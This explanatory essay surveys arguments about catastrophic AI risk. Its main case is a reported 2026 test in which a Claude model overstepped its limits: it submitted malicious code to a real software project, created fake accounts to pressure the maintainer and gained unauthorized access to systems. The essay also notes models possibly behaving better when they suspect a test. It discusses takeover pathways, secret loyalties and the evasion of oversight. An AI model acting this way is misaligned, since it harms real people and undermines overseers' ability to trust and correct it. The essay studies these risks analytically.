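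Gallow finds two other biases, toward keeping one's present desires and toward leaving oneself more choices later. He finds none toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources as such. For a disruptive new kind of agent, surviving may even leave more to chance than shutting down. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

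These criticisms succeed against any argument that rational choice by itself leads to catastrophe. They are less reassuring about the systems companies build, because companies don't choose their AIs' goals at random. They train AI agents to finish long tasks in the world, where money, information and access to computers are often useful. That training might make the agents more inclined to seek power than a system with random goals would be, or it might give them scruples like Thorstad's. Gallow calls for less speculation and more empirical work.

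### Knowing that something is wrong

Misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad notes that a system would be misaligned if it slightly overvalued people drinking green tea, but it would hardly conquer the world to make them drink more. The argument for catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs everything.

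People who expect this point to two kinds of training failure. In *reward misspecification*, designers reward something other than what they want. One program, which lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One program trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

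Thorstad replies that those programs were very simple, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

A test in July 2026 gave much better evidence about whether models act on such understanding. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations.

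*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute found no resulting harm and said the conditions did not reflect how customers use the model. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs across all seven models the institute reviewed. Only one of those 10 runs came from the other six models, which had 79 runs between them.

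Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its justifications for this were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

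This undermines Thorstad's reply. A model's correct answer to a moral question is weak evidence of how it will behave during a long task. But the incident gives much less support to the claim that AI will seek enough power to disempower humanity. The model pursued extra access so it could finish a narrow assignment. That is a small example of the pattern Bostrom described, but we can't infer from it what the model would do with a real opportunity to take over a country.

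It is also unclear whether models' behavior is improving. Newer Claude models behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they were aware of being tested. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the cases it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it starts to suspect a test three times out of four, the measured rate will fall from 20% to 5%, even though its behavior in the real world is no better.

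### How rare such behavior is

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems, during tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

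Four cases in 481 million is a far lower rate than nine in 43, but most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model little reason or opportunity to attack anyone, while the UK test gave it both. An earlier, narrower search had also missed one of the four cases. The argument about takeover depends more on how often a model misbehaves when misbehavior would bring it a large advantage, and nobody can measure that safely in the real world.

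Anthropic judges that its models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports this with several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behavior. If they did have such a misalignment, Anthropic rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

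METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

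If METR is right, the reassurance will weaken as models improve. A company can't use the limits of its 2026 models as evidence about a system that could outplan governments. The company would need to know that that system had acceptable goals, or that people could still stop it.

### People who would use AI to seize power

People have wanted to rule the world before, so explaining why a person might try requires no theory of AI motivation. Their need for other people's help usually stops them. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

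Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers, officials and technical experts. They identify three main dangers. A head of state or company could deploy AI that is loyal to the leader instead of to the law or the institution. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that would persist even after other organizations adopted them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons development or hacking.

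A plot is much more likely to be exposed if it requires many people. If it needs 200 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is only about 2%. With five people, the chance is about 90%. Real conspirators choose allies they trust, and people are more likely to speak out once others have, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail.

Replacing people with AI could also make a coup harder. Thousands of copies of the same model would tend to make the same decision, so if its makers had trained it reliably to refuse unlawful orders, the whole force might refuse at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want companies to train models not to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and make sure that no single person controls the most capable systems. The main weakness of these measures is that they depend on institutions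 whose leaders may be plotting the coup. A president or chief executive who can order engineers to retrain the model can have them train it to obey unlawful orders.

For now, armies and police forces consist mostly of people. Even Ukraine's drone war needs pilots, mechanics and factory workers. Long before AI could replace soldiers and police, an aspiring dictator could use it to watch opponents and identify disloyal officers, but would still need enough people to carry out arrests.

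A coup in one country would also fall short of an existential catastrophe. To cause one, the new regime would have to permanently dominate the rest of the world, including states with nuclear weapons. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the elite split, the army defected or a foreign power intervened. AI could plausibly weaken each of these threats. A regime with an automated army would have less to fear from mutiny, and its founder could leave instructions for AI systems to enforce after the founder's death. But there is no precedent for a permanent regime, and the people who set one up might make mistakes in the instructions or quarrel about them.

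Making AI obedient can reduce the danger from AI systems while increasing the danger from their owners, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey someone planning a coup. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup could also make AI itself more dangerous. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and infrastructure, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself, including control of physical systems that it might never have gained alone.

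### Whether defeat would mean extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future but may live on in comfort. Evidence that AI could cause enormous disruption does not establish that it could cause any of these. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction would also have to explain why every attempt to intervene, adapt or hide would fail.

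A RAND study published in May 2025 examined that case directly. Its first author, Michael Vermeer, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They considered nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. The study's conclusions on the three, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, differ considerably.

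| Threat | Conclusion | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely scattered |
| Disease | Not shown to be likely, but impossible to rule out | Isolated communities would probably survive |
| Deliberate, extreme warming | A true extinction threat | Unclear what AI would contribute, and the preparations would be hard to hide |

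Vermeer thinks some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fallout couldn't contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Civilization might collapse, but the survivors could eventually rebuild it.

Humanity might survive even a disease that killed 99.99% of people. More than 800,000 would still be alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. But a city of a million would have only about 100 survivors, with no working hospitals or power supply. According to the RAND study, such a reduced population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, so extinction might follow later even if nobody was trying to cause it.

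The study identifies four abilities that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- It would have to have extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and keep its actions hidden.
- It would need to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer and his colleagues conclude that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, though they think someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Operating without people may be the hardest. If an AI still relied on human workers for power and repairs, killing most of humanity would probably shut it down before it could find the survivors. A cautious AI would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until it had replaced them.

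The claim that an AI would need to aim for extinction is less well supported. It follows from the three threats the study chose, none of which would plausibly kill everyone by accident. People have unintentionally driven many species to extinction by clearing forests or draining wetlands. Yudkowsky usually warns of this kind of extinction. He expects a superintelligence to use the world's resources for something else and leave nothing for people to live on. An AI could do that without wanting anyone dead, though it would first need overwhelming control and a vast industry.

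### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, criticized RAND for calculating how hard it would be to kill everyone at once. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they intend to rule. The group cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of nine million, and led the country to surrender. An AI that had gained permanent control could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction.

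The Dutch surrender after the bombing of Rotterdam shows that a country can give up after few deaths, and that a surrender need not be permanent. German troops had already overrun much of the country by then, and the threat to bomb other cities was credible because everyone could see the planes. The occupation ended after five years because Allied armies came from outside. If an AI controlled the whole world, no outside army would exist to help. But to gain that control, it would have to overcome many governments at once, some of them with nuclear weapons.

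The group also objects that RAND had no reason to assume an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. That is a fair criticism of any claim that AI could not cause extinction. But RAND claims only that extinction would be very hard to bring about, and saying that unknown methods might exist doesn't show how likely that is.

The strongest part of the reply is that a permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, so RAND's findings on survival don't address that danger. If an AI in permanent control never had any reason to harm people, humanity might live on indefinitely as its dependents. But if its goals or circumstances could change, the risk to the survivors would add up over time. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year that it would decide to get rid of people comes to about 63% over a thousand years.

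Some philosophers deny that losing control would necessarily be so bad. Thorstad notes that one can question whether the most harmful forms of disempowerment will occur, or hold that wiser successors could have a better future than humans would. People who lived well under a benevolent AI might agree, but they would have no remedy if it stopped being benevolent, and no way to correct it if it was wrong about what was good for them.

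### Losing control without a defeat

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. AI companies' usual tests of dangerous capabilities cover the sudden kind. The gradual kind is harder to test for because it could result from millions of ordinary decisions to use AI, with no single model doing anything alarming.

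Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues developed this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats all of them risks losing the money and labor it depends on. If AI did most of this work, institutions could ignore people's wishes with much less risk. Governments funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent, since many of them give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

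People could grow richer throughout this process. Suppose the economy grows by 15% a year while the share of it that people control falls by a tenth each year. People's total income then grows by 3.5% a year and doubles in 20 years, but their share of the economy drops to 12%. Voters might be pleased with their rising income and not notice their shrinking share until companies and AI systems had far more money than voters to spend on influencing politics.

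Each kind of dependence could reinforce the others. Companies that no longer needed workers could press governments for laws that suited automated firms. Governments that no longer needed taxpayers would have less reason to resist, and AI-written media could persuade the public to accept the result. A country that insisted that humans make decisions might fall behind its competitors, which would discourage others from doing the same.

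The main weakness in this account is that companies and data centers have human owners, so wealth produced by AI goes to people unless the owners or the law give it away. The more likely early result is that a few owners become extremely powerful, which looks more like a slow coup than the disempowerment of everyone. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that owners who delegate every decision to AI because it performs better may lose real control even though they remain the legal owners. How much control they lost would depend on whether they still understood what their AI systems were doing and could replace them.

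As long as people can vote, regulate and switch AI systems off, they can reverse a gradual loss of control. Switching the systems off would do more harm as hospitals, farms and power grids came to depend on them. At some point it might kill more people than the public would accept, but that point would probably have no clear date. Forecasts of this process are therefore hard to test, and a government that waited for proof could act too late.

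This route avoids most of the obstacles that RAND found. People themselves would hand over the physical systems, so no AI would have to capture them or hide what it was doing. To cut costs, companies would build the industry that could run without human workers. Extinction would still need a further cause, such as competition for land and energy that left too little for people. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment argument expects that people could lose all power and go extinct, either suddenly or gradually, and thinks this could be more likely than not. This personal forecast assumes that AI will surpass people in all areas within about five years.

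### Ways to survive

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne approach the problem from the other end in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They reduce the case for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one of these is false, which gives four kinds of story:

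- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

A general technical plateau looks less likely since 2026, when AI sped up its own research and solved important open problems in mathematics. But AI could become superhuman at science and still be unable to predict a war years ahead or find every hidden submarine, and those limits might prevent a takeover.

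A ban would need the cooperation of companies and countries that fear falling behind. A serious accident might persuade them, but it would have to be bad enough to frighten governments and limited enough for people to recover. A ban might also have to last as long as anyone had the computers and knowledge to break it, and better algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed.

An aligned AI system need not be morally perfect. It could coexist with people if it had little interest in the resources they need, or valued their survival enough to leave them some. The behavior of Mythos 5 is a reason to doubt that companies can yet make AI even reliably restrained, at least when a task rewards unrestrained behavior. Every sufficiently powerful system that anyone built would also need this restraint, including copies that criminals or hostile governments had altered.

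Oversight has to work for just as long. If overseers failed to stop a dangerous system only once in a thousand years on average, the chance of at least one failure over a century would be about 10%. They might improve with practice, and they could use trusted AI to watch less trusted systems. But METR has doubts about whether present methods would detect a serious misalignment, which suggests that current practice still falls far short of such oversight.

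Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make rough estimates of the probability of doom by asking how likely it is that all four fail.

| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 66% |

Someone fairly pessimistic about every story should therefore expect doom, while someone who gives each an even chance should expect survival. As in Carlsmith's estimate, each probability depends on the earlier steps. If the technical plateau fails because AI improves very quickly, governments have less time to agree on a ban and researchers have less time to solve alignment. A later story that has an even chance when considered separately might then have a chance of 20% or less.

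The four stories also set a low standard for success. In the alignment story, humanity survives if powerful AI leaves people alive, even if the AI makes every important decision from then on. To avoid an existential catastrophe, people would also have to keep the ability to change course.
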